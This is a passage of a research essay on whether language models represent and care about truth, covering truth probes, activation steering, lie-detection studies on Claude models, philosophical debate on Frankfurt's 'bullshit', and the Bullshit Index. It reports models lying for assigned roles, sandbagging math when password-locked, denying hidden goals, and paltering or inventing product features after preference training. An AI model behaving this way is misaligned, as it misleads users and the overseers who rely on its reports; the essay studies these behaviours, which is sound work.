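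Popular misconceptions offer a partial test, because many people believe them but researchers know they are false. If a probe trained on ordinary facts also classified these misconceptions as false, that would be evidence that it doesn't track popular belief. It could still be tracking what experts or encyclopedias state. To rule that out, researchers would need to know the truth about questions that experts get wrong, which is rarely possible.

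### Changing the activations

A probe can also extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who predicts stock prices by reversing his uncle's tips, because his uncle is always wrong. The man's predictions are accurate, but his uncle doesn't believe them or trade on them. To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers can change that signal in the model's activations and see whether its answers change.

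Marks and Tegmark had models label statements about Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". While a model processed a false statement, they shifted some of its activations along a truth direction. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from average activations for statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and shifting true statements the opposite way scored 0.97. A direction from a standard probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the output.

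The direction based only on likelihood complicates this evidence, because it scored 0.70 for false statements and 0.54 for true ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest this could be because truth and likelihood almost coincide for the Spanish statements, and they list the result among their open questions.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied the idea to answers that models write in their own words. First, they fitted a probe to each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using labeled answers from *TruthfulQA*. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens.) The best one told true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the 48 most accurate heads and shifted their activations each time the model produced a token:

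$$x_h \rightarrow x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $x_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\theta_h$ is its direction from false answers to true ones, $\sigma_h$ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The researchers found the directions on one part of the test and measured the effect on another. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The combined score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones:

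| Model | True answers, before → after | Combined score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Shifting LLaMA's activations in random directions raised its combined score only to 31.2%, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the activations contain something that affects how truthfully the model answers, and that LLaMA and its successors could give many more true answers than they normally did without being taught any new facts.

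But the direction may not represent truth. Part of Vicuna's gain came from giving fewer informative answers, whose share fell from about 93% to 84%. The direction might instead represent a cautious speaker, whom these models could also be prompted to imitate. Putting example questions and answers in LLaMA's prompt worked better than shifting its activations (49.5% against 43.5% on the combined score, when both used 5% of the questions). A probe could also get part of its accuracy from style, because surface features reveal many of the true answers in *TruthfulQA*.

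Li and colleagues also tried the directions from *TruthfulQA* on other tests without adjusting them. Accuracy improved, but by much less than on *TruthfulQA*. When LLaMA had to rank a correct answer above a plausible false one, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

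### Recognizing a name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers at all. It identifies features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts, and works out how they affect one another.

Researchers found features in a language model that are active by default and lead it to decline questions. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress these. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name is familiar, so the model answers that he plays basketball. When someone asks about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the features for declining stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

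The process can also fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the features for declining, although the model had no title to give. The invented dissertation titles for Adam Kalai might have a similar cause, but nobody has traced those answers.

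A model needs a mechanism roughly like this one to abstain on birthdays it hasn't seen, but this one responds to how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact about that person. Someone's birthday may be missing from the training text even if their name appears there thousands of times. The account also rests on a few examples, which the researchers traced in a simplified copy of the model that doesn't reproduce all of its computation.

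A 2026 paper by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), claims in its subtitle that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If so, signals of recall have a further weakness, because a model's internal states will look much the same whether it recalls a fact or confidently recalls a wrong association. Some of the errors on Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists may be examples of such wrong recall.

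### Detecting lies in newer models

Most of the results so far concern models from 2023 or earlier. In November 2025, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared a wide range of methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. In each of their five settings, a model makes false statements despite some evidence that it has the correct information:

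| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it has the information |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Makes false claims that suit an assigned role | It answers correctly without the role |
| Harm Pressure | Picks a wrong option when the user hints at a harmful purpose | It picks the right one when the wording is neutral |
| Password Lock | Gets math problems wrong after training to do so | It solves them when the prompt contains a password |
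| Secret Side Constraint | Denies knowing of a coded instruction | It follows such instructions |
| Auditing game | Denies having a hidden goal that it learned in training | It sometimes reveals the goal in response to unusual prompts |

Developers most need lie detection where they can't check the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore barred methods from using labeled examples from the five settings, but allowed labels on unrelated material.

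Further training on unrelated examples of honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception improved the models' honesty the most, raising the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. With both methods, the rate was close to 80% or higher in three settings, but it improved least on the hidden goal. Steering the activations toward honesty also helped, but less than these simpler methods.

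Quoting a conversation back to the model and asking whether it contained false statements detected lies surprisingly well. The average AUROC was 0.82, even though three of the five settings used models trained to lie or to hide what they could do. When the judge was the same model after honesty training, the average rose to 0.88. Training a model to make a false statement in one situation evidently didn't stop it from recognizing the statement as false in another.

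Truth probes did worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported an AUROC of 0.964 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, tested on a different kind of lie from those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues used a similar method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and got 0.696, which they raised to 0.816 by reading only the last token and adjusting other settings. Their probes also generalized poorly to lies about the hidden goal. The researchers stopped working on probes after these early results and warn that more development might improve them. However, they found one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for correct multiple-choice answers, that detected every lie in the Harm Pressure setting. A signal can evidently be very reliable for one kind of question without tracking truth in general.

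In ordinary conversations, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of replies. Wang and colleagues think this may be close to the share of replies that contain a false statement the model could recognize as false, but they don't know the real share. If it were only 1%, at least four out of five flags would be false alarms.

Other recent findings are also mixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that only some models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models tend to have stronger ones. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on more complex sentences and on answers to questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) is about detectors that fail on role-play and rely on spurious correlations. It cites another 2026 paper, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.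 If a truth direction changes in this way, a probe fitted to isolated statements may become unreliable in a long conversation.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception, because a model can mislead people without stating anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some openly available models can do this reliably.

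The evidence indicates that many models contain a usable signal of whether a statement is correct, and that this signal does more than track likelihood. Developers could train a model to rely on it more, whether or not that would amount to caring about truth. But the signal doesn't cover every fact. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the activations can at best indicate that the date is missing. The model may still give an answer when it lacks the fact, as it did when asked about Karpathy's paper.

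## Frankfurt's notion of bullshit and the case that ChatGPT produces it

A model that contains a signal of truth may still produce answers with little regard for it. Some philosophers think that language models never have any regard for truth and that their output is therefore bullshit, in the sense Harry Frankfurt (1988) gave the word in *On bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986 and released as a book in 2005. Whether they are right depends on what concern for truth involves and whether a program can have it or lack it.

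### The bullshitter and the liar

For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". He describes a speaker at a Fourth of July celebration who goes on about his great and blessed country and the divine guidance its founders enjoyed. The speaker isn't trying to make anyone believe something he thinks is false, so he isn't lying. He hardly cares what the audience believes about the founders, as long as they see him as a patriot with deep feelings. (Frankfurt calls this humbug, which he treats as a politer word for much the same thing.)

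Frankfurt's best-known case comes from a memoir by Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. She had just had her tonsils out and told Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt suspects that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but takes the story at face value to see what the complaint could be. On that reading, Wittgenstein was bothered that Pascal hadn't tried to describe her feeling accurately, rather than that she had tried and failed. She wasn't lying either, because she did feel bad.

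A liar must think he knows the truth, and he chooses his words to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and it may happen to be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. He considers bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying because a liar at least responds to the facts.

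| Kind of speech | How the speaker relates to the truth | Can the statement be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Tries to report it and gets it wrong | No |
| Lie | Tries to lead the hearer away from it | By accident, on some definitions |
| Report of a hallucination | Tries to report it, but seems to perceive something that isn't there | By luck |
| Confabulation | Fills a gap in memory without noticing and believes the result | By luck |
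| Bullshit | Lets other aims decide what to say | Yes |

Frankfurt writes that people can't avoid bullshit when circumstances require them to talk about something they know nothing about. Developers put language models in a similar position when they use benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Whether bullshit needs a pretense

Frankfurt's essay gives two accounts of the bullshitter. In the first, he does not care whether what he says is true. The second adds that he tries to mislead his audience about what he is up to. Frankfurt calls this the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic". The Fourth of July speaker meets both conditions, since he performs for his own benefit but presents his speech as a tribute to the founders.

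Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) point out in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that some of Frankfurt's other examples seem to meet only the negative condition. Pascal was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about injured dogs. Frankfurt counts advertising among the clearest cases of bullshit, but people expect advertisers to say misleading things. The makers of Marlboro's cowboy advertisements probably didn't even pretend to believe that smokers are as brave as cowboys.

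However, Frankfurt needs the positive condition to separate bullshit from "bull sessions". In a bull session, people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to them. The participants aren't much concerned with truth, but they don't pretend to be. On the negative account alone, their talk would be bullshit, and so would a novel, since a novelist doesn't mind that her sentences are false.

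Frankfurt later leaned toward the negative account. In a 2002 reply to a critic, he called a lack of concern with truth the "defining feature" of bullshit and accepted that there could be more than one kind. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this lack of concern "alethic indifference", after the Greek word for truth.

Even the negative condition is open to dispute. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Sarah Fisher (2024) notes that philosophers have offered counterexamples to every part of Frankfurt's account. For instance, a student who hasn't done the reading may take care to write only true sentences, because a mistake would give her away. Many teachers would still call her essay bullshit. Rival definitions focus on speaking without enough evidence or with too little concern for the audience.

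In 2002 Frankfurt replied to a critic, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Deeper into Bullshit* argues that Frankfurt describes only one kind of bullshit, which depends on the speaker's state of mind. Cohen is interested in a kind that depends on the text. His main example is academic writing so obscure that nobody can make it clear without turning it into a different claim. One sign of this is that adding or removing a "not" leaves the text just as plausible as before. An honest person can write such a text, or read one, believe it and repeat it.

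Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) recounts Frankfurt's reply to Cohen. Frankfurt asked what "clear" means, since Cohen had declined to define it, and how unclear a text must be to count as bullshit. He also pointed out that a text may seem obscure because it is original and complex, and that scholars may clarify it later.

By Cohen's main test, most of ChatGPT's errors aren't bullshit, because they are clear. The title it invented for Adam Kalai's dissertation, for example, is clear but false. Cohen also recommends criticizing the text instead of the process behind it, because the process is hidden. This is good advice about people, but a language model's process is less hidden, because researchers can study its training and activations. Frankfurt's question about how the text came about is therefore easier to investigate for a model than for a person.

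### The argument by cases

People began calling ChatGPT a bullshitter almost as soon as it was released. Fisher quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote in 2022 that someone could ask it how we know dinosaurs had a civilization and get a convincing set of made-up facts. Hicks and colleagues turned the charge into an argument. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit if he doesn't. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has four premises:

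1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to the truth of its output.
4. If it has intentions, they fit its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text, so it is again indifferent.

The argument is appealing because it seems to avoid the question of whether a language model has a mind. Critics of the first premise can point to bull sessions and novels. Hicks and colleagues reply that Frankfurt allowed for several kinds of bullshit, and that the danger he described doesn't depend on pretense. Someone who talks without caring about the truth can blur the distinction between true and false for listeners, whether or not he hides his indifference.

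The third premise treats indifference as the mere absence of an attitude. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and seems to perform speech acts such as asserting. A book also contains meaningful text, but it doesn't produce new text in reply to a reader.

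This answer rules out rocks and books, but the premise still has counterexamples. An automatic departure board at a railway station has no intentions, and it produces new, meaningful text that travelers read as statements of fact. By the third premise, the board is indifferent to the truth, so its message that the 9:15 leaves from platform 4 is soft bullshit. Hardly anyone would agree, because the board's designers built it to display the right platform, and what it displays depends on where the trains are. Someone who talks in her sleep also has no attitude toward the truth of what she says, and we don't usually call that bullshit.

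One could instead require a positive attitude of indifference, as when a person knows that a claim may be false and does not care. Fisher mentions this option, which would make the charge depend on whether ChatGPT has attitudes at all. Without this requirement, the argument needs a claim that ChatGPT differs from the departure board in how its designers built it and how its output depends on the facts, whether or not ChatGPT has intentions.

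### Whether a mindless system says anything

Fisher also doubts that a language model can be a speaker. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither says anything, because saying something normally requires the right intentions. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* similarly objects that the charge misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent.

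Fisher nevertheless thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right. ChatGPT's developers designed it to respond to prompts, so its output takes the place of a reply in a conversation. She therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* without mentioning attitudes. A system does it when someone asks it for a fact and it makes a claim without assessing whether the claim is true.

Unlike the broader definition, this one exempts novels and fiction written on request. It also exempts the departure board, if checking against the railway's data counts as an assessment. A model that only predicts the next token bullshits whenever it makes a claim in reply to a factual question, even when the claim is true. A system that checks its claims doesn't bullshit, even if its sources are wrong, just as a person who sincerely repeats a newspaper's mistake isn't bullshitting.

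In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, Britain's prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied with a story in which Major was shaking hands at a local event in the summer of 1992 and stepped too close to the edge. In the story, he came out soaked and smiling while photographers took pictures, and the episode endeared him to the public. A month later, she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that no credible source reported such an incident.

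It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. She withdraws this explanation in a footnote because other users still got false accounts with the same or similar prompts. Sampling can give different answers to the same question, so the model could have produced both replies without any change in how it worked. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it presupposes that Major fell into a pond, much as Mollick's question presupposes that dinosaurs had a civilization.

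The example still illustrates the behavior Fisher wants developers to build in. A system could compare a draft with online sources and remove or flag whatever doesn't match. It could also recognize a factual question before answering and direct the user to an authoritative source. If someone asks for the distance between two cities, ChatGPT can pass the question to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates the answer from the cities' coordinates. Fisher thinks ChatGPT isn't bullshitting when it does this, and she concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to.

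By her definition, though, a system can avoid bullshitting and still be useless as a source of facts. She doesn't require the sources to be good, so a system that checked every claim against a horoscope column would no longer be bullshitting. A system that released only claims it had judged false wouldn't be bullshitting either. She thinks it would be doing something closer to lying.

It is also unclear what counts as an assessment. Fisher writes that, as far as we know, predicting the next token doesn't include one. But if a model's activations contain a signal of truth that affects its answer, the model may be assessing the claim as it produces it, without any outside source. Her definition doesn't say whether the signal has to represent truth itself or something like the familiarity of a name is enough.

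### Designed to convince or to be correct

Hicks and colleagues write that large language models "are not designed to represent the world at all". Their explanation of how ChatGPT works mostly covers pretraining. They grant that true sentences are often likely, because people are more accurate than chance. But a human bullshitter is also right some of the time, since some truth makes bullshit more convincing.

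The fourth premise is fairly accurate as a description of base models, because the pretraining loss has no term for truth. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings before releasing it in 2022, and one aim of post-training is to reduce confident falsehoods. Developers therefore design assistants partly for accuracy, so the premise is false as a general statement about them.

Developers can reward something other than what they aim for. Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing or more correct depending on which of the two was rewarded. Knowing that a model was post-trained is therefore not enough to tell whether it learned to give correct answers or only convincing ones.

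Someone could object that a model rewarded for correct answers still cares only about the reward, not truth. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter pays attention to facts when they affect whether he will get away with what he says. But a student who studies only for the grade isn't bullshitting when she writes down what she has learned, because she needs correct answers to get the grade. She might start bullshitting on questions where the teacher can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

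If this comparison is right, whether an assistant bullshits depends on the subject. The charge is most plausible where raters couldn't check the answers, as with the long passages and programs that Wen's evaluators had to judge in a few minutes. It is much weaker for common misconceptions, which raters can look up, and for arithmetic, which developers can check automatically.

Whether a model produces bullshit may also depend on its developer. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post about the article *The deep illusion*, claims that the critique fits DeepSeek rather than ChatGPT. In the HAUNT test, DeepSeek resisted false statements about films and books less than GPT did, which gives some support for a difference in degree. But both assistants invented a title for Kalai's dissertation, and Hicks and colleagues' argument is about how language models work in general, so if it is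 sound, it applies to both.

### Bullshit machines and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that ChatGPT is a bullshit machine even if it isn't itself a bullshitter. Suppose a student hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The student doesn't care whether the essay is true but wants the teacher to believe that an attentive person wrote it. The student is then the bullshitter, and ChatGPT is the tool. They add that ChatGPT does more than a pen, which a person can also use to write bullshit, because ChatGPT supplies content and a pen doesn't.

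The claim depends on how someone uses the program. According to Hicks and colleagues, a student who cared about truth wouldn't use a program notorious for making up sources. Yet many people ask ChatGPT for facts because they want to know them, and often get them. The two lawyers who filed invented precedents needed real ones to win their case. They were careless about checking ChatGPT's answers, which is different from being indifferent to whether the answers were correct.

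Hard bullshit requires something like an intention to mislead people about one's agenda. Hicks and colleagues are less confident that ChatGPT meets this condition, but offer two ways it might.

The first argument relies on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive, and some philosophers explain the aims of minds in a similar way. Hicks and colleagues compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, in which people keep and breed what serves their purpose. They think its function is to imitate human speech, and so to present itself as a conversational partner with beliefs and intentions. If it has no such states, it misleads people about what it is by performing this function.

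But this reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. If selection gives a system its function, then selection for correct answers gives it the function of answering correctly. Post-training includes some selection of this kind. A defender of the hard-bullshit charge would have to explain why imitation counts as ChatGPT's function and accuracy doesn't.

Their other proposal uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and wants. A chess player, for example, might say the computer wants to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues claim that we predict ChatGPT's behavior badly if we assume it wants to convey truths, and better if we assume it wants to pass for a person.

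Assuming that an assistant wants to be right predicts its answers about well-known facts quite well, but assuming that it wants to sound knowledgeable works better for questions about obscure dissertations. Neither assumption neatly fits DeVilling's transcript, in which the model gave an exact time for Tokyo and then took it back. The idea that ChatGPT wants to pass for a person also fits poorly with its habit of telling users that it is an AI.

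Hicks and colleagues add that, whether or not the program has intentions, someone involved is trying to deceive the reader about the nature of the enterprise. That is true when a student submits a generated essay, but much less true when a person asks ChatGPT a question knowing that it is a program.

### True answers and the word "hallucination"

Hicks and colleagues want to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit". A person who hallucinates has an abnormal perceptual experience, but a language model perceives nothing. "Hallucination" also suggests that something unusual happens when a model gets a fact wrong, although the model predicts tokens the same way whether it is right or wrong. They also worry that the word encourages exaggerated ideas of what models can do. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom they cite, says it may let a model's makers blame the model for errors they are responsible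 for.

Hicks and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's true and false answers are both bullshit because the same process produces them. Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit to counterfeits supports them, since a counterfeit's fault lies in how it was made. Frankfurt also writes that if Pascal got her phrase about the dog from somebody else, she was repeating it mindlessly. ChatGPT might be doing something similar when it correctly states that Paris is the capital of France. It can do so because people who cared about the truth wrote it, even if nothing in ChatGPT shares their concern.

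Still, a shared process is weak evidence of indifference. A person uses the same memory to recall one phone number correctly and another incorrectly, and we don't conclude that she didn't care about getting them right. It matters more how the process responds to the facts. The Fourth of July speaker would give much the same speech if the founders had been scoundrels, as long as the audience liked it. But if France moved its capital and people wrote about the move, a model trained on the new text would probably name the new capital.

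Although every answer consists of predicted tokens, the activations behind a known fact and an unfounded guess can differ. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names help determine whether the model answers or declines, which may be why it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

That finding helps the case for "confabulation", Edwards's preferred term. People confabulate when their brains fill a gap in memory without any intention to deceive. Hicks and colleagues object that this word also comes from human psychology, that it wrongly suggests false answers are exceptional, and that it implies a general attempt to be accurate. But it describes the Karpathy error quite well, because the model recognized the name, lacked a correct title and filled the gap.

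Like "hallucination," the word "bullshit" is borrowed from human life. It suggests an attitude toward truth that a program may not have, so it seems no less misleading. Defining a hallucination as a plausible false statement avoids implying that the program perceives anything. That definition can be useful even if the word was a poor choice, just as people can talk about computer viruses without thinking they are biological.

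Each of these words fits some kinds of false answer better than others. A model that repeats the myth about cracking knuckles resembles someone passing on hearsay. A model is closer to a liar when it contradicts an answer it otherwise gives consistently because its role calls for it, as in the MASK tests. "Bullshit" fits best when training has made answers more convincing without making them more correct. Because these errors have different causes, a remedy for one may do little for another.

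### Consequences of the label

Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests the wrong remedy. The word implies that the system misperceives the world, in which case connecting it to a good source should help. They wrote in 2024 that attempts to fix the problem this way had failed.

Training a model on a database only makes it more likely to produce text resembling the database. The model can instead consult the database while answering, but it then has to turn the user's question into a query and write a reply based on the result, and it can go wrong at either step. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 often struggled to put a problem into a form that Wolfram|Alpha could use. They also doubt that training models to reason step by step would completely fix this.

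Hicks and colleagues were right that giving a model a source doesn't guarantee a true answer as long as the model writes the reply. But "failed" was too strong even in 2024. By their own account, Wolfram|Alpha had moderately improved ChatGPT's answers to simple mathematical questions, and models with a web browser had already beaten GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA*. Writing out the reasoning can also fix errors, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Hicks and colleagues might answer that such a system is no longer just a language model, a possibility they raise themselves, but then their argument covers fewer of the assistants people use.

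Better accuracy doesn't by itself refute the charge that ChatGPT produces bullshit, since a human bullshitter would also make fewer mistakes with an encyclopedia open in front of him. But better accuracy does weaken the practical case for using the word, because anyone who took "bullshit" to mean that good sources are of little use would give up on something that reduces errors.

Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the Bullshit*, draw on Frankfurt to argue that generative AI systems are neither tutors nor collaborators. They hold that the systems are irresponsible by nature, whereas some educators suggest that students can use them if they take responsibility for the accuracy of the output.

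Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that calling the output bullshit conflicts with current thinking about good teaching, undermines efforts to reduce the harm AI does in education and hides opportunities for reform. He still allows for criticism of AI that uses better-targeted concepts. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, adds that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. This objection has some merit, because Frankfurt worried that people who bullshit too much may lose the habit of attending to how things are, and that worry applies more naturally to a student who hands in a generated essay than to the program that wrote it.

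Calling ChatGPT's output bullshit could be accurate even if it is unhelpful in a classroom, so Routledge's objection doesn't refute that description. The objection is relevant to Hicks and colleagues' case for using the word, though, because they recommend it as good science communication as well as a more accurate term. In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) separates the question of what it means to call bullshit on an AI program from the question of when doing so is a good idea. Researchers could help answer the second question by telling some students that ChatGPT hallucinates and others that it bullshits, then counting how often each group checks its answers.

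## Measuring indifference to truth

To tell whether a system that gives a false answer is mistaken, deceptive or indifferent to the truth, researchers have to compare what it asserts with what it believes, or with whatever functions as belief in it. A mistaken system asserts what it believes, but its beliefs are wrong. A consistent liar asserts the opposite of what it believes. An indifferent system would make much the same claims whatever it believed. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantified this comparison with the Bullshit Index.

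### The Bullshit Index

For each statement in a set, the researchers record two things. The first is $p$, the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true when they ask it directly. The second is $y$, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average of $p$ over the statements the model asserts, $\mu_0$ is the average over those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of $p$, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts. The quantity $r$ is a correlation between belief and claim, so it lies between −1 and 1.

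Take four statements and three invented models that hold the same beliefs about them:

| Statement | Belief | Truth-teller | Liar | Indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | asserts | denies | asserts |
| B | 0.8 | asserts | denies | denies |
| C | 0.2 | denies | asserts | denies |
| D | 0.1 | denies | asserts | asserts |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

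The truth-teller's average belief is 0.85 for the statements it asserts and 0.15 for those it denies. The standard deviation is 0.354 and $q$ is one half, so $r$ is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99. The liar's averages are reversed, so its $r$ is −0.99, but the index ignores the sign. Both models score low because what they say depends on what they believe. The sign of $r$ is needed to tell which one is lying. A model that faithfully reports false beliefs also scores low, so the index doesn't count honest mistakes as bullshit.

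A high score is weaker evidence, because a selective liar could also make the claims in the last column. Suppose A and C concern a rival company's products, and B and D concern the products of the company that runs the model. The model is then truthful about the rival and lies about its own company. Each of its claims depends on a belief, yet the index is 1. Calculating the index separately for each company's products would expose this, but only if the researchers thought to divide the statements that way.

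The formula also fails for a model that asserts everything. Such a model is about as indifferent to truth as a speaker can be, but its index is undefined because it has no denied statements to average.

### Training a shop assistant to please

The main experiment uses Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks about one feature. The assistant also has a list of each product's features, sometimes with gaps. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario, in which the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, was listed as lacking it, or had no entry for it. They then compared two Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. They used another language model to record what the assistant claimed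 in its replies.

| Model | Product data | Assistant claims the feature, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Has it | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| | No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% |
| | Lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | Has it | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| | No entry | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| | Lacks it | 18.8% → 70.9% |

A completely indifferent assistant would claim the feature equally often in all three situations. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed it 76 percentage points more often when the product had it than when the product lacked it. Afterward, the gap was 30 points, so its claims still depended on the data, but much less. On the original scenarios, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training did little to confuse the model about the facts and mainly made it less committed to reporting them.

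One example shows the difference between error and indifference. A customer wants the cheapest microwave oven with a quick-start button. Ovens at $471 and $566 have one, and the data for a third, at $377, lacks this detail. Before the training, Llama-3-8b correctly reported all this but then mistakenly recommended the $566 oven as the most affordable match. After the training, it said that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

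The "before" models already replied like chat assistants, so the experiment shows the effect of one further round of training, not the difference between a base model and an assistant. The reward was also unusually narrow, since commercial developers train for more than shoppers' immediate satisfaction.

### True statements that mislead

Liang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, label replies for four kinds of bullshit. All four became more common on Marketplace after the training. The increases below seem to be in percentage points:

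| Kind | Meaning | Example | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Appealing language without substance | A red car combines "style, charm, and adventure" | 39.8 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid commitment | A product "may" improve results in "some" cases | 26.8 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | A fund's strong past returns, without its high risks | 57.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | A drone service greatly reduces delivery times | 55.6 |

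The same training raised each kind by only about 4 to 10 points on two other sets of prompts, one about advice from assistants and one about politics.

To estimate the harm, the researchers measured how well customers' final choices served them and calculated how much worse these choices were when a reply contained each kind of bullshit, holding the other three constant. Paltering lowered the quality of these choices by 0.49 units on the researchers' scale before the training and 0.89 after it. Unverified claims lowered it by similar amounts before and after (0.58 and 0.53), and empty rhetoric had no clear effect. Weasel words did slight harm before the training and no detectable harm afterward.

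Paltering is the most harmful of the four, but it fits poorly with Frankfurt's idea of speech without concern for truth, because a skilled palterer has to know which facts to leave out. A model that palters could also score close to zero on the Bullshit Index, since it asserts only what it believes. More paltering is therefore evidence that a model misleads people, but the cause may not be indifference to truth.

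The category of weasel words has the opposite problem, because it can include honest speech. The labeling instructions list "might" and "could" as warning signs, but a model needs such words to avoid overstating uncertain claims. On one set of prompts about conspiracy theories, the judge found weasel words in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's replies. Liang and colleagues suggest that models use vague language strategically to avoid commitment on controversial claims. Some of the vague language may have been appropriate caution, and the label doesn't separate caution from evasion.

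### Reasoning and conflicts of interest

Liang and colleagues wrote BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios, to test whether prompts make a difference. It has 100 assistant roles, such as car salesperson or financial adviser, each with four versions of the background information. In each version, a user asks six questions, including whether the assistant recommends the product and a leading question that plays down its flaws. They tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and openly available ones such as Meta's Llama-3.3-70b.

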